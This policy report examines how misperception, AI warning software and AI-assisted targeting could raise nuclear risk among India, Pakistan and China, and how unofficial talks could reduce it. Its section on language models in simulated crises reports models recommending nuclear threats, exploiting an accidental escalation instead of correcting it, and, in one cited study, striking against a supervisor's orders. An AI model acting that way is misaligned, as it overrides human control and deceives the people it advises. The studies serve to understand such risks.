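Invented numbers show the strength and the limit of her argument. Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Against 50 launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is about 0.5 per cent, and five would survive on average. Against ten launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is about 35 per cent. Assuming independence also overstates the defender's safety, because many launchers would become visible at once if the attacker learned to recognise one type of camouflage.

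Some of these fears may therefore be accurate. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to remain relatively secure in the near term, but they think smaller forces may become more vulnerable, and they name India, North Korea and Pakistan. Several kinds of evidence would separate a sound fear from an exaggerated one:

- **Tracking.** An occasional photograph of a launcher is of little use if the launcher moves before the next satellite passes. The threat is much greater if the rival can follow it continuously.
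- **False detections.** Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 launchers drive among 9,900 similar trucks. Software that recognises 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other trucks would mark 95 launchers and 495 harmless vehicles.
- **Speed and number of weapons.** The attacker needs missiles that arrive before the target moves, and enough of them for every target it must hit.
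- **Realistic tests.** Repeated success against decoys, bad weather and an opponent who is trying to hide counts for much more than a demonstration.

India's worry that its submarines could be found is reasonable. The K-15 missile's short range limits where they can patrol, which leaves an enemy less sea to search. Better information would not remove that weakness. When a fear is well founded, talks would confirm it, and the state would then have to protect its forces better or seek an agreed limit on the threat.

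### An accident mistaken for an order

Sometimes the event is real but no government intended it. Targeting software may pick the wrong object, or false navigation signals may send a drone across a border. Sahar Khan adds that if a drone's launch site is hidden, India could blame Pakistan's army for an armed group's attack. The danger in these cases is that one government wrongly concludes that its rival's leaders chose to act, and retaliates. Such events can also happen without AI, as when India accidentally launched a BrahMos missile into Pakistan in March 2022.

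A denial may do little good, because a government that had ordered the attack could also deny it. The accused government may also need hours to find out what its own equipment did, and its silence in the meantime looks like guilt.

The talks should also address forged messages. Sethi imagines an AI-generated video in which a national leader makes a nuclear threat. Someone outside both governments could make such a video. She also fears that intruders could read or alter messages within NC3, but her main example, breaking its encryption, depends on quantum computers, not AI.

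### How far an alarm should change an officer's mind

How much an officer should believe an alarm depends on the machine's error rates and on how likely the officer thought an attack was beforehand. The numbers in this example are invented. An alarm detects 99 per cent of attacks and sounds falsely on 1 per cent of the occasions when there is no attack. If the officer's prior belief in an attack is *p*, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the belief after the alarm:

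chance of attack = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*))

In a quiet month the officer might put *p* at 0.1 per cent. Out of 100,000 such occasions, 100 would be attacks. The alarm would sound for 99 of the attacks and for 999 of the 99,900 harmless occasions. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms would be real, or about 9 per cent.

In a crisis the officer might put *p* at 10 per cent. Then 10,000 of the 100,000 occasions would be attacks, and the same machine would give 9,900 true alarms and 900 false ones, so an alarm would raise the officer's belief in an attack to about 92 per cent. The table shows the belief after an alarm for several priors and false-alarm rates, with detection fixed at 99 per cent.

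| Belief before the alarm | False-alarm rate 0.1% | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 2% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 69% |

Talks on doctrine can change an officer's prior belief about how ready the rival is to strike. If Pakistani officers explained which steps their forces take when they disperse for safety, Indian officers would have less reason to read dispersal as the start of an attack. Chinese officers could do the same for the missiles they keep ready to launch. Such talks could also raise the prior if an officer learned that the rival was readier to strike than expected.

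Talks on AI could help correct the error rate that officers assume for their warning software. A supplier's figure may come from tests in easy conditions, and no state has tried its warning software in a nuclear war. Suppose officers believed that false alarms occurred 0.1 per cent of the time when the true rate was 1 per cent. In the quiet month, they would think an alarm meant a 50 per cent chance of attack, when the true chance was 9 per cent. Specialists from each side could compare the conditions in which such software fails without revealing where their sensors are. Each side would also learn how far the other relies on automatic alarms, and so how it might react to a missile test.

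An independent second sensor can do more than either kind of talk. If it has the same error rates as the first and stays silent, the officer's belief returns to its starting level of either 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent. If it also sounds, belief in the quiet month rises from 9 per cent to about 91 per cent. But two systems that use the same satellite images may share an error, in which case the second alarm adds little. Checking also takes time, and India and Pakistan would have only minutes.

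### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In the alarm example, it amounts to assuming that the error rate is lower than it is. Recent experiments suggest that the bias is real but that its size depends heavily on who is using the machine.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found the largest effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, published in July 2026. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, chosen because their AI system nearly always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people declined 36 per cent of the time without AI and 6 per cent of the time when they could consult it. In another experiment, without money at stake, average confidence rose from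 30 to 76 with AI available, while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 per cent.

Participants did slightly better when they gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, asking for AI advice less often and answering more accurately. But when the advice appeared automatically, as it might on a military display, they declined to answer only 7 per cent of the time even with money at stake, against 39 per cent without AI. This matters because an officer who cannot confirm an alarm needs to be able to say so. However, untrained participants answering film trivia for ten cents are in a very different position from officers in a warning centre.

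Soldiers may do better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got advice, sometimes wrong, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

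Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. Those shares include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public when they count only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjust for differences such as age and background in AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still under way. This gives some support to the idea that information about a system's performance can improve how people use it.

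Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew disregarded the identification and shot it down. A dialogue that taught officers only to distrust machines could therefore make some mistakes more likely.

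The experiment cannot show why the cadets' results differed from the public's, because the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets had studied AI in their training. It also could not measure failures to act when a system gives no warning. Neither sample included Indians or Pakistanis, and the Chinese participants in the wider survey were urban civilians. No published experiment described here tested Indian, Pakistani or Chinese military officers.

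### Language models in simulated crises

A second group of experiments tests large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as advisers or leaders. These experiments are relevant because staff officers may use such models to summarise intelligence or draft options.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), the broadest test, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Half concerned escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the name of the deciding state, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 11.2 per cent of answers for India, 12.3 per cent for China and 19.9 per cent for Pakistan. Almost all of these recommendations were for threats. No model chose nuclear use in more than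 2 per cent of its answers.

The higher figure for Pakistan need not reflect bias. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use, and the models' answers often drew on a state's declared policy. In a small sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use pledge. But an Indian analyst using such a model to think through a Pakistani decision could not easily tell whether the answer reflected doctrine or a quirk of the training data.

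The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek, one of the models in use in China's armed forces, was the least consistent, with complete agreement on 25 per cent. Baidu's ERNIE chose nuclear options least often of the eight models. A military version with its own data and instructions could behave differently from the versions that Jensen and colleagues tested. The test also had no human comparison group, used multiple-choice questions and ran only in English.

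Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Results in English may therefore not hold for Chinese, Hindi or Urdu.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to simulating an accident that a rival mistakes for an order. It reported, in February 2026, 21 simulated nuclear crises, totalling 329 turns, between three models playing the leaders of invented superpowers. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a leader's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games.

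The models did not always try to correct the mistake, and some treated the rival's belief that they were reckless as an advantage. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its own escalation only 25 per cent of the time, and no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons much more readily in games with a deadline, although Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other details in those scenarios.

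These results show that a misperception about an accident can persist when one side gains from it, which is a reason to doubt that a government would explain its errors promptly. They are weak evidence of how often this would happen between people, because no humans played, Payne's instructions gave one of the leaders a taste for risk, and the setting resembled the cold war rather than South Asia.

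Earlier tests had broadly similar results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found dangerous behaviour in 12 models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not prevent it. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues compared how models and US national security experts responded to a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

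Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early simulation, also in 2024. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each of five models controlled eight nations through a 14-day crisis and chose from 27 actions. All five were prone to sudden escalation. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite this simulation as evidence that models escalate more than people do, but the comparison with people comes from Lamparth's study.

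### What the crises of 2019 and 2025 show

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot, inside Pakistan, on 26 February. The next day Pakistan carried out its own air strikes, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot, whom it released on 1 March.

Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wrote in his 2023 memoir that during that crisis his Indian counterpart believed Pakistan had begun to prepare nuclear weapons for a strike. Pakistan's army chief told Pompeo this was untrue and said he believed India was preparing its own. Pompeo recalls spending several hours persuading each side that the other was not getting ready for nuclear war. He is a single witness with a reason to stress his own role, but if he is right, both governments misread the other's nuclear preparations at the same time.

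The other mistake is better established. On 27 February, Indian air defences shot down an Indian Mi-17 helicopter near Srinagar, killing the six airmen on board and a civilian on the ground. The head of India's air force admitted the error that October. Trained crews had misidentified a friendly aircraft over their own territory on a day of air combat, when they had little time to decide and already thought an unidentified aircraft was likely to be hostile. The public record contains no claim that AI caused either mistake.

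The May 2025 fighting is a harder test because both sides used large numbers of drones and much more false material circulated. Gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck what it described as terrorist infrastructure in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft.

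Drones crossed the border in both directions over the next few days. India said Pakistan had sent between 300 and 400 on the night of 8 May, possibly to test air defences and gather intelligence, while Pakistani ministers at first denied attacking India. Pakistan said it had brought down dozens of Indian drones. This public disagreement over who had sent what and why shows how drones can confuse attribution, but not what either command believed in private, since a government may deny an attack it knows it made.

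An Indian officer made the main public claim about AI, saying that a targeting system had been 94 per cent accurate. Nazir and Imtiaz conclude that roughly one strike in 17 might have been wrong. The figure cannot support that conclusion without more detail. It could describe how many real targets the system recognised, how many of its identifications were right or how closely weapons landed, and people may have checked its suggestions before anyone fired. The officer may also have made the claim partly to impress Pakistan. Pakistani planners who took it at face value may now overrate what Indian AI can do, though no published evidence shows that any did.

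The spread of false information is well documented, but there is little evidence that it affected decisions. Nazir and Imtiaz report that a synthetic recording of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media after the Indian strikes of 10 May, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They argue that these forgeries could easily have led to a longer conflict and possibly a nuclear confrontation. They base this on another commentary and identify no official in either country who believed the recording or acted on it. A convener should therefore treat the claim of near escalation as conjecture.

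The nuclear signals were similarly ambiguous. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division. Pakistani officers could have seen this as a threat to their nuclear command, whatever India intended. News outlets reported the same day that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. The report may have been a deliberate warning, the result of internal confusion, or a mistake, and each would call for a different Indian response.

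A ceasefire took effect that afternoon. President Trump announced it and took credit for mediation. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that the two armies' directors of military operations had agreed to it directly by telephone. That call is also evidence against Nazir and Imtiaz's claim that the two countries have no crisis hotline "worthy of the name". But the ceasefire does not show that either side had understood the other correctly during the previous four days.

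| Belief | Evidence from 2019 and 2025 | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm is real | India shot down its own helicopter in 2019 | That either side received a false nuclear alarm |
| Activity is preparation for an attack | Pompeo's account of nuclear fears on both sides in 2019 | That drones or the strike on Nur Khan led Pakistan to expect a nuclear attack |
| The rival's AI can find hidden weapons | India's claim of 94 per cent accuracy | That Pakistan believed it or changed its forces because of it |
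| An accident or forgery is an official act | Forged recording of a nuclear alert in 2025 | That a decision-maker took it as genuine |

Retired officers could move some of these claims out of the last column. Indian and Pakistani officers could separately write down what they saw at a given hour, what they concluded and what they considered doing. A convener could then look for places where one side's conclusion did not match the other's intention. It would be easier to start with the events of 27 February 2019 than those of 10 May 2025, because more of the participants have left service and both governments have less to lose.

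## Choosing the participants and the level of the talks

A convener has to decide which states to invite and whether serving officials should attend. The choice of states is harder, because India, Pakistan and China plan against different enemies and China does not officially recognise India as a nuclear power. Any group will either leave out a state that matters to one participant or include one that another participant would rather not meet.

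### Four possible groups

India and Pakistan have the most experience of nuclear agreements with each other. They promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, agreed in 2005 to give notice of ballistic missile tests, and agreed in 2007 to reduce the risk from nuclear accidents. Topychkanov (2021), in *Enhancing South Asian Nuclear Dialogues*, classes all three agreements as unverifiable, but the two governments could extend them. Talks between the two could also deal directly with the mistakes of 2019.

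India is the main objector to this format because it leaves out China. *Reinvigorating South Asian Nuclear Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (Saalman and Topychkanov, 2021) reports this complaint from Indian experts. India could hardly trade limits on the missiles it builds with China in mind for concessions from Pakistan.

Talks between China and India would address the rivalry that concerns India most. Officials could explain what each country's no-first-use promise covers and how China's move towards faster launch fits with its promise. China and India signed five agreements on border management and military conduct between 1993 and 2013. But according to Topychkanov, as of 2021 they had never held official talks on nuclear confidence-building measures.

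China objects to official nuclear talks with India because they would come close to recognising India's arsenal. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty counts only states that tested before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India tested later and never signed the treaty. These talks would also leave out Pakistan's short-range missiles, which Indian experts raised repeatedly in the SIPRI workshops.

A meeting of India, China and Pakistan would fit India's view of its own position and could address problems the three countries share. An Indian political expert recommended three-way talks on dual-capable missiles. China and Pakistan have no formal alliance and do not accept that their relationship has a nuclear side. Both deny any joint nuclear effort, although some Indian analysts fear a nuclear war against the two together. Chinese experts told Saalman and Topychkanov that three-way talks would force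 China to take sides and to acknowledge both neighbours as nuclear-weapon states. Pakistani experts were more open to the idea.

The widest group would add outside powers, above all the United States and Russia. Including the United States is attractive because it drives much of China's planning. A large forum could discuss general principles for AI or weapons in space, but could do little about how an Indian officer should interpret the movement of Pakistani launchers. Several Indian experts doubted that India or China would accept a formal outside role, and one wanted deeper Russian and American arms cuts before other countries opened up. A forum that included India and Pakistan alongside the five recognised nuclear powers would also revive China's objection about status.

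Talks on AI alone would avoid part of that objection, since states without nuclear weapons discuss military AI too. China could attend without conceding anything about India's arsenal, as long as nuclear forces were not on the agenda.

### Information that reaches a third state

In talks with Pakistan, India has to assume that anything it says may reach China. Topychkanov describes a concern that greater openness between India and Pakistan would make India more vulnerable to China, because Pakistan and China share information.

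Topychkanov adds that China "might be concerned" that data given to India would reach Australia, Japan and the United States, India's partners in the Quad strategic forum. He words this more tentatively than India's concern, so a convener should ask Chinese participants about it before designing talks around it. He suggests that India's 2018 deal for a Russian air defence system, which the United States opposed, might persuade China that India acts independently. That is weak reassurance, because a country can buy Russian missiles and still share intelligence with the United States.

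Each state can therefore disclose only what it would be willing to tell every eventual recipient. If India were willing to tell Pakistan, but not China, how many surveillance drones it keeps near the border, it would probably give Pakistan no figure or one too vague to help. Three-way talks would make clear who receives the information, but India would still have to accept China as a recipient.

The problem is much smaller for some subjects than for others. Indian engineers could explain that certain kinds of camouflage netting make image-recognition software mistake lorries for launchers, and India might lose little if the explanation reached Beijing. It would lose more if a list of its launcher bases did.

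### The SIPRI study of 2021

Saalman and Topychkanov used workshops and interviews to gather proposals from military, nuclear, political and regional experts in China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. They identify the experts by nationality and field but do not name them.

The experts disagreed about which countries the problem involves. Indian, Russian and American experts took a broad view, while Chinese and Pakistani experts concentrated on India and Pakistan. The Chinese experts also denied that China affected nuclear relations in the region, and most of them thought a nuclear clash between India and Pakistan unlikely. One exception was a Chinese nuclear expert who proposed unofficial talks between China and India and named the Quad, to which China does not belong, as a possible forum for wider discussions.

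Saalman and Topychkanov then sorted the proposals into three classes but did not rank them within each class. The table regroups all 28 proposals by who would take part.

| Participants | More viable | Moderately viable | Less viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | Notice of nuclear accidents at sea | Security talks that include pandemics, demographics and climate; a joint statement like the Soviet–US one of 1990; hotlines, advance notice and promises not to target key sites; exchanges of data on forces, doctrine and incidents | A restraint regime with a no-first-use pact; exercises based on real crises; liaison between nuclear command centres |
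| China and India | Nuclear dialogue | A restraint regime with a no-first-use pact | None |
| China, India and Pakistan | None | Nuclear dialogue; a joint declaration on low alert; talks on dual-capable missiles | None |
| South Asia as a region | Exercises on generic scenarios | A nuclear risk reduction centre | Bans on simulated attacks and forward basing; bans on multiple warheads for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, on silos for such missiles, and on short-range nuclear weapons; submarine sanctuaries |
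| Wider groups or outside powers | A forum on strategic stability; talks on arms control in space; consultations on AI and autonomous weapons | Limits on arms supplies; outside mediation or a platform for talks; nuclear discussions in existing forums; limits on the use of hypersonic gliders; forums on cyberattacks | None |

China–India dialogue ranks high partly because China objects less to two-way than to three-way talks, and partly because experts had already discussed the subject in unofficial (track 2) talks. The AI consultations would broaden UN talks on autonomous weapons to cover effects on nuclear risk. For three-way dialogue, Saalman and Topychkanov recommend starting at track 2 and including the United States, Russia or both, so that China would not be caught between India and Pakistan.

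Two researchers assigned the classes by their own judgement, without a vote or scoring system. They estimated how easily each proposal could begin, not how much danger it would remove. Five of the six proposals in the top class are talks or exercises, and all five had track 2 precedents. Most of the measures that would restrict weapons or military movements are in lower classes. A convener can use the ranking to choose a first meeting, but it is a poor guide to which proposals would make a crisis safer.

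Some entries are also out of date. The joint declaration on low alert was based on the assumption that all three states kept their warheads apart from their missiles, though the study noted even then that this might be changing in China. SIPRI's more recent estimates of deployed warheads cast doubt on the assumption for India as well.

One American expert warned that limiting AI development would be difficult because private companies do much of the work and the technology also has civilian uses. Most participants preferred agreements on how states use new technologies rather than limits on developing them.

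### Officials, private experts or both

Track 1 talks carry authority but are less candid, because officials tend to repeat positions their ministries have already approved. An Indian military expert told Saalman and Topychkanov that India and Pakistan avoid formal joint statements partly because of the public recriminations that follow at home. Officials who expect such a reaction have little reason to admit uncertainty about a warning system.

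Private experts at track 2 talks can admit doubts because no government has to defend what they say, but their knowledge goes out of date. Saalman and Topychkanov think retired practitioners remain valuable because many have seen earlier confidence-building measures succeed or fail. That experience is useful for hotlines and missile notifications but less so for AI, since an officer who retired five years ago may never have used the software serving officers now rely on. A track 2 meeting on military AI therefore needs engineers and people who left government recently.

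Track 1.5 talks let officials hear the discussion firsthand and report it to their ministries. But the officials' presence makes it harder for a government to deny that it is negotiating.

A meeting in Colombo in June 2026 shows how much the level of the talks matters to India. Yousaf (2026), in *Pakistan, India hold Colombo dialogue*, cited unnamed sources who said that foreign ministry officials from both countries had attended, which would make the meeting track 1.5, or semi-official. On 29 June the Indian foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, said there had been "no official participation, no official support or involvement", according to The Pioneer's *India has no role in India-Pak track 2 talks* (2026). Singh (2026), in *All Channels to Pak are Currently Closed, No Updates Expected*, names one serving Pakistani diplomat among the participants and none from India. If that list is complete,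 the meeting was semi-official for Pakistan and private for India.

Misri went further than a denial, saying the government took "no cognisance" of such events. Deniability lets Indians and Pakistanis meet while their governments are not speaking, but it also lets either government disregard whatever the participants agree.

### The record of unofficial talks

Yousaf reports that Indians and Pakistanis have met unofficially several times since the fighting of May 2025. Daily FT's *India, Pakistan hold backchannel talks in Colombo* (2026) mentions talks in both Colombo and Bangkok in the same week of June. The participants in Colombo were well connected and included M. M. Naravane, a former Indian army chief, Ram Madhav of the BJP, India's governing party, and Sherry Rehman, a Pakistani senator and former minister. They discussed crisis communication, terrorism and water, and press accounts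 do not mention AI. Madhav dismissed the description of the event as track 2 talks.

The best-documented unofficial meeting to include China, India and Pakistan took place in Kathmandu from 23 to 25 November 2022. APLN organised it with the Toda Peace Institute, a research body, and APLN's *Managing Strategic Risks in Asia and the Pacific* summarises the discussion. The 26 participants came from nine countries and included former officials and military figures. They were given commissioned papers on the three states' "nuclear trilemma" and the results of an online workshop held that February.

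Participants discussed AI only briefly. They suggested that some uses of AI, such as early-warning systems, might stabilize deterrence, while cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles could undermine it. They thought emerging technologies offered an opening for conversations among the three states, and suggested that India and Pakistan could agree not to attack each other in cyberspace. They wanted discussions to include both policy and technical specialists.

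The Kathmandu group also said that China and India must add a nuclear component to their political and military dialogue. Nearly four years later, the two governments' boundary negotiators met in Beijing. Xinhua's *China, India hold special representatives talks on boundary question in Beijing* (2026) lists border management, boundary negotiations and cross-border cooperation, but not nuclear weapons or AI. This is only one official summary, and the two sides may have discussed these subjects privately, but there is no public sign that either government took up the proposal.

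Ideas from such meetings could plausibly reach officials. Saalman and Topychkanov note that several Chinese, Indian and Pakistani experts brief serving political, military and technical staff, and the Colombo group discussed how to pass its ideas to official channels. Neither example shows that a briefing changed a policy. A convener should ask the organisers of older India–Pakistan series, such as the Neemrana, Chaophraya and Ottawa dialogues, whether they have discussed AI and whom they briefed afterwards.

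### Relations in late 2026

Official contact between India and Pakistan is minimal. Singh describes the Indian government's policy as shunning all contact, with terrorism as the central issue. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said on 21 November 2026 that a restart of talks "depends on New Delhi", according to The Express Tribune's *Dar puts onus of talks on India* (2026). He complained about India's 2019 changes to the status of Jammu and Kashmir and its decision to hold in abeyance the Indus Waters Treaty, which governs shared rivers. He also said India had declined Pakistan's offer of an international investigation into the Pahalgam attack.

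The day before, Pakistan's climate minister, Musadik Malik, had arrived in New Delhi for a forum of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO). It was the first visit by a Pakistani federal minister since 2023, and India's government called it multilateral cultural engagement (Sam, *Pakistani Minister Musadik Malik Arrives In Delhi For SCO Forum*, 2026). Malik said Pakistan was open to evidence-based discussions (The Express Tribune, *India urged to choose talks over provocation*, 2026). The visit shows that India will receive a Pakistani minister for a regional body's event, though it did not reopen bilateral talks.

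Pakistan's plan for strategic restraint dates from the 1990s and covered nuclear weapons, missile competition and risk reduction, according to Dawn (2025), which also lists further proposals from 2012. India dismissed them, citing different priorities and China as "the primary threat". General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, called for reciprocal measures again on 22 April 2025, the day gunmen carried out the Pahalgam attack.

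India thus has two separate reasons for declining. Pakistan could conceivably satisfy India on terrorism, but it could not limit China's arsenal. An offer that covers only Indian and Pakistani weapons would not address India's concern about China, however good relations between India and Pakistan become.

China and India are talking much more. Xi Jinping met India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, in New Delhi on 12 September 2026, during Xi's first trip to India in seven years, according to Hindustan Times' *PM Modi, Xi welcome 'steady progress' in India-China ties at BRICS meet* (2026). Xi called the two countries partners, not rivals. Tourist visas and direct flights have resumed, and an October 2024 agreement restored patrols at two disputed places on the border.

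The boundary itself has not moved. The Pioneer's editorial *India-China Boundary Talks* (2026) notes that the August round dropped the phrase "early harvest", which had referred to quick agreements on parts of the line. It also mentions reports that patrols came face to face near Taksing, in Arunachal Pradesh, in late July. Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026) reports that army commanders held talks for nearly ten days in November, with an Indian foreign ministry official present, to ease tension on that frontier before winter. These meetings give China and India working channels that India and Pakistan lack. Adding nuclear forces or AI to the talks would still take a political decision by each government.

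### Whether terrorism and Kashmir must come first

Many Indians argue that talks with Pakistan should wait until it stops supporting terrorism. Singh says bluntly that India should no longer negotiate at gunpoint or under a nuclear threat. On this view, starting with nuclear risk would be especially bad, because it might teach Pakistan that nuclear danger gets India to negotiate. Pakistan could also delay talks by insisting on progress over Kashmir or the Indus treaty first.

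India and Pakistan concluded the agreements of 1988, 2005 and 2007 while Kashmir remained in dispute, which is evidence against the claim that a settlement has to come first. The 2007 agreement came only seven months after the Mumbai train bombings, which killed more than 180 people and which India blamed on militants based in Pakistan. The two governments were holding regular talks at the time, however, so this example is weaker evidence on whether they could reach agreement without political contact.

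The Lahore Declaration of February 1999 is a better argument for waiting. In it, India and Pakistan promised to guard against accidental and unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Within months they were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir, after Pakistani forces crossed the line that divides the territory. Indians who distrust talks can fairly say that the declaration did not restrain Pakistan, although it addressed accidents and Kargil was a deliberate operation.

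India and China have held 25 rounds of boundary talks since 2003 without agreeing on a line. In August 2026 India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, attributed the return to normal relations to peace on the border, according to The Week's *Ahead of possible India visit of Xi Jinping, Doval puts border peace* (2026). India did not demand a settlement. China's president, Xi Jinping, wants progress on the border and on wider relations at the same time, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Modi conduct in-depth exchange of views* (2026).

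The equivalent condition for Pakistan would be a long period without a major attack that India traces to Pakistani soil. This is more realistic than a settlement of Kashmir, but an armed group that opposed the talks could stop them with one attack. The governments would then lose contact just when a misunderstanding was most dangerous.

Opinion in India varies. In May 2026 Dattatreya Hosabale, a leader of the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation linked to the BJP, said that "doors for engagement should remain open". A retired diplomat who had attended earlier unofficial rounds told Yousaf that some Indian participants favoured dialogue but that Modi's government was not ready to move. India will probably insist, at least in part, on settling disputes before holding official talks. That is no reason to postpone unofficial talks, which have continued without progress on terrorism or Kashmir.

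### What each host, chair and level would cost

Small neighbouring countries are the easiest hosts, because nobody has to visit a rival's capital when meetings are held in Sri Lanka, Nepal or Thailand. But these hosts have little power to bring in senior officials, and a neutral location does not guarantee secrecy. News of the Colombo talks, for example, reached the press within days.

Russia has more influence. The Chinese and Indian defence ministers met in Moscow on 4 September 2020, during that year's border crisis, and the foreign ministers met there on 10 September, both times around SCO meetings. Those talks did not cover nuclear weapons, and a Russian expert later told Saalman and Topychkanov that Russia might not be able to play the same role in talks on strategic stability. Participants at Kathmandu condemned Moscow's nuclear rhetoric over Ukraine, which would make Russia a difficult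 host for talks on restraint. An American host would increase any Chinese worry that information was reaching Washington.

An outside chair can keep the discussion from turning into an exchange of accusations and may bring funding, but India may object to third-party involvement. A Russian expert in the SIPRI study advised outsiders to provide a platform and leave the design of any arms control to the region. The Kathmandu group wanted Asians to lead, host and pay for the talks. Co-chairs from the participating countries would meet that wish, but one side could then halt the series by withdrawing its chair.

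Online meetings cost little and make it easier to include younger specialists. But Topychkanov warns that online discussions leak more easily, that some countries block common video services, and that senior practitioners often refuse to discuss nuclear matters online. Online meetings suit introductions and technical lectures better than a discussion of how officers respond to an alarm.

Track 1 talks could be years away, because India would first have to resume contact with Pakistan and China would have to relax its position on India's status. Track 1.5 would let officials join the discussion directly, but after Colombo, inviting a serving Indian diplomat might cause the Indian delegation to stay away. The easiest way to begin is with separate India–Pakistan and China–India meetings at track 2, each with some technical specialists and the same Indian experts at both. Indian participants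 could then raise their concerns about China without requiring China to meet with Pakistan. New Delhi has already said it will ignore such meetings with Pakistanis. The organisers would have to accept this and budget for private briefings in each capital afterwards.

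## Setting the agenda on forces, doctrine and AI

The India–Pakistan and China–India meetings can share a five-item agenda covering definitions, doctrine, force modernisation, AI by function, and conduct in a crisis. Each discussion builds on the one before it. For example, Indian specialists cannot judge how dangerous an error in Chinese warning software would be until they know whether China would launch on a warning alone, and the two sides cannot usefully discuss that question until they agree on what "launch on warning" means.

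| Item | Question to ask | Misperception it addresses | Likely refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | What do your officials count as AI, as NC3 and as human control? | Assuming that an "automated" system runs on AI | India may resist definitions that make AI itself sound dangerous |
| Doctrine | What would make your forces raise their readiness, and what must they confirm before firing? | Taking a protective step for preparation to attack | Pakistan will not say when it would use nuclear weapons first, and India will not say how it would answer a small nuclear strike |
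| Force modernisation | Which of your rival's capabilities does each new system answer? | Overrating the rival's ability to find or intercept weapons | India will not discuss weapons meant for China in front of Pakistanis, and China will deny that its forces affect South Asia |
| AI by function | What does the software produce, who checks it, and how long do they have? | Believing a false alarm, or overrating the rival's surveillance | All three will withhold the performance of their sensors and the layout of their NC3 |
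| Crisis conduct | How would you show that an event was an accident, and what would convince you that the other side's was? | Taking an accident for an order | India and Pakistan will avoid re-examining a real crisis together |

### Agreeing on terms

Even the term "artificial intelligence" needs a definition. Stefanovich, writing in Topychkanov's volume, quotes an encyclopaedia of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces that treats knowledge-based systems as a branch of AI. These include expert systems, which draw conclusions from a store of knowledge about a subject. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a January 2026 paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses a narrower definition for nuclear command that includes only systems trained on large datasets and excludes those that follow pre-programmed rules. A government using the narrower definition could truthfully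 deny having AI in its warning centre even if it relied on rule-based software to recommend a response.

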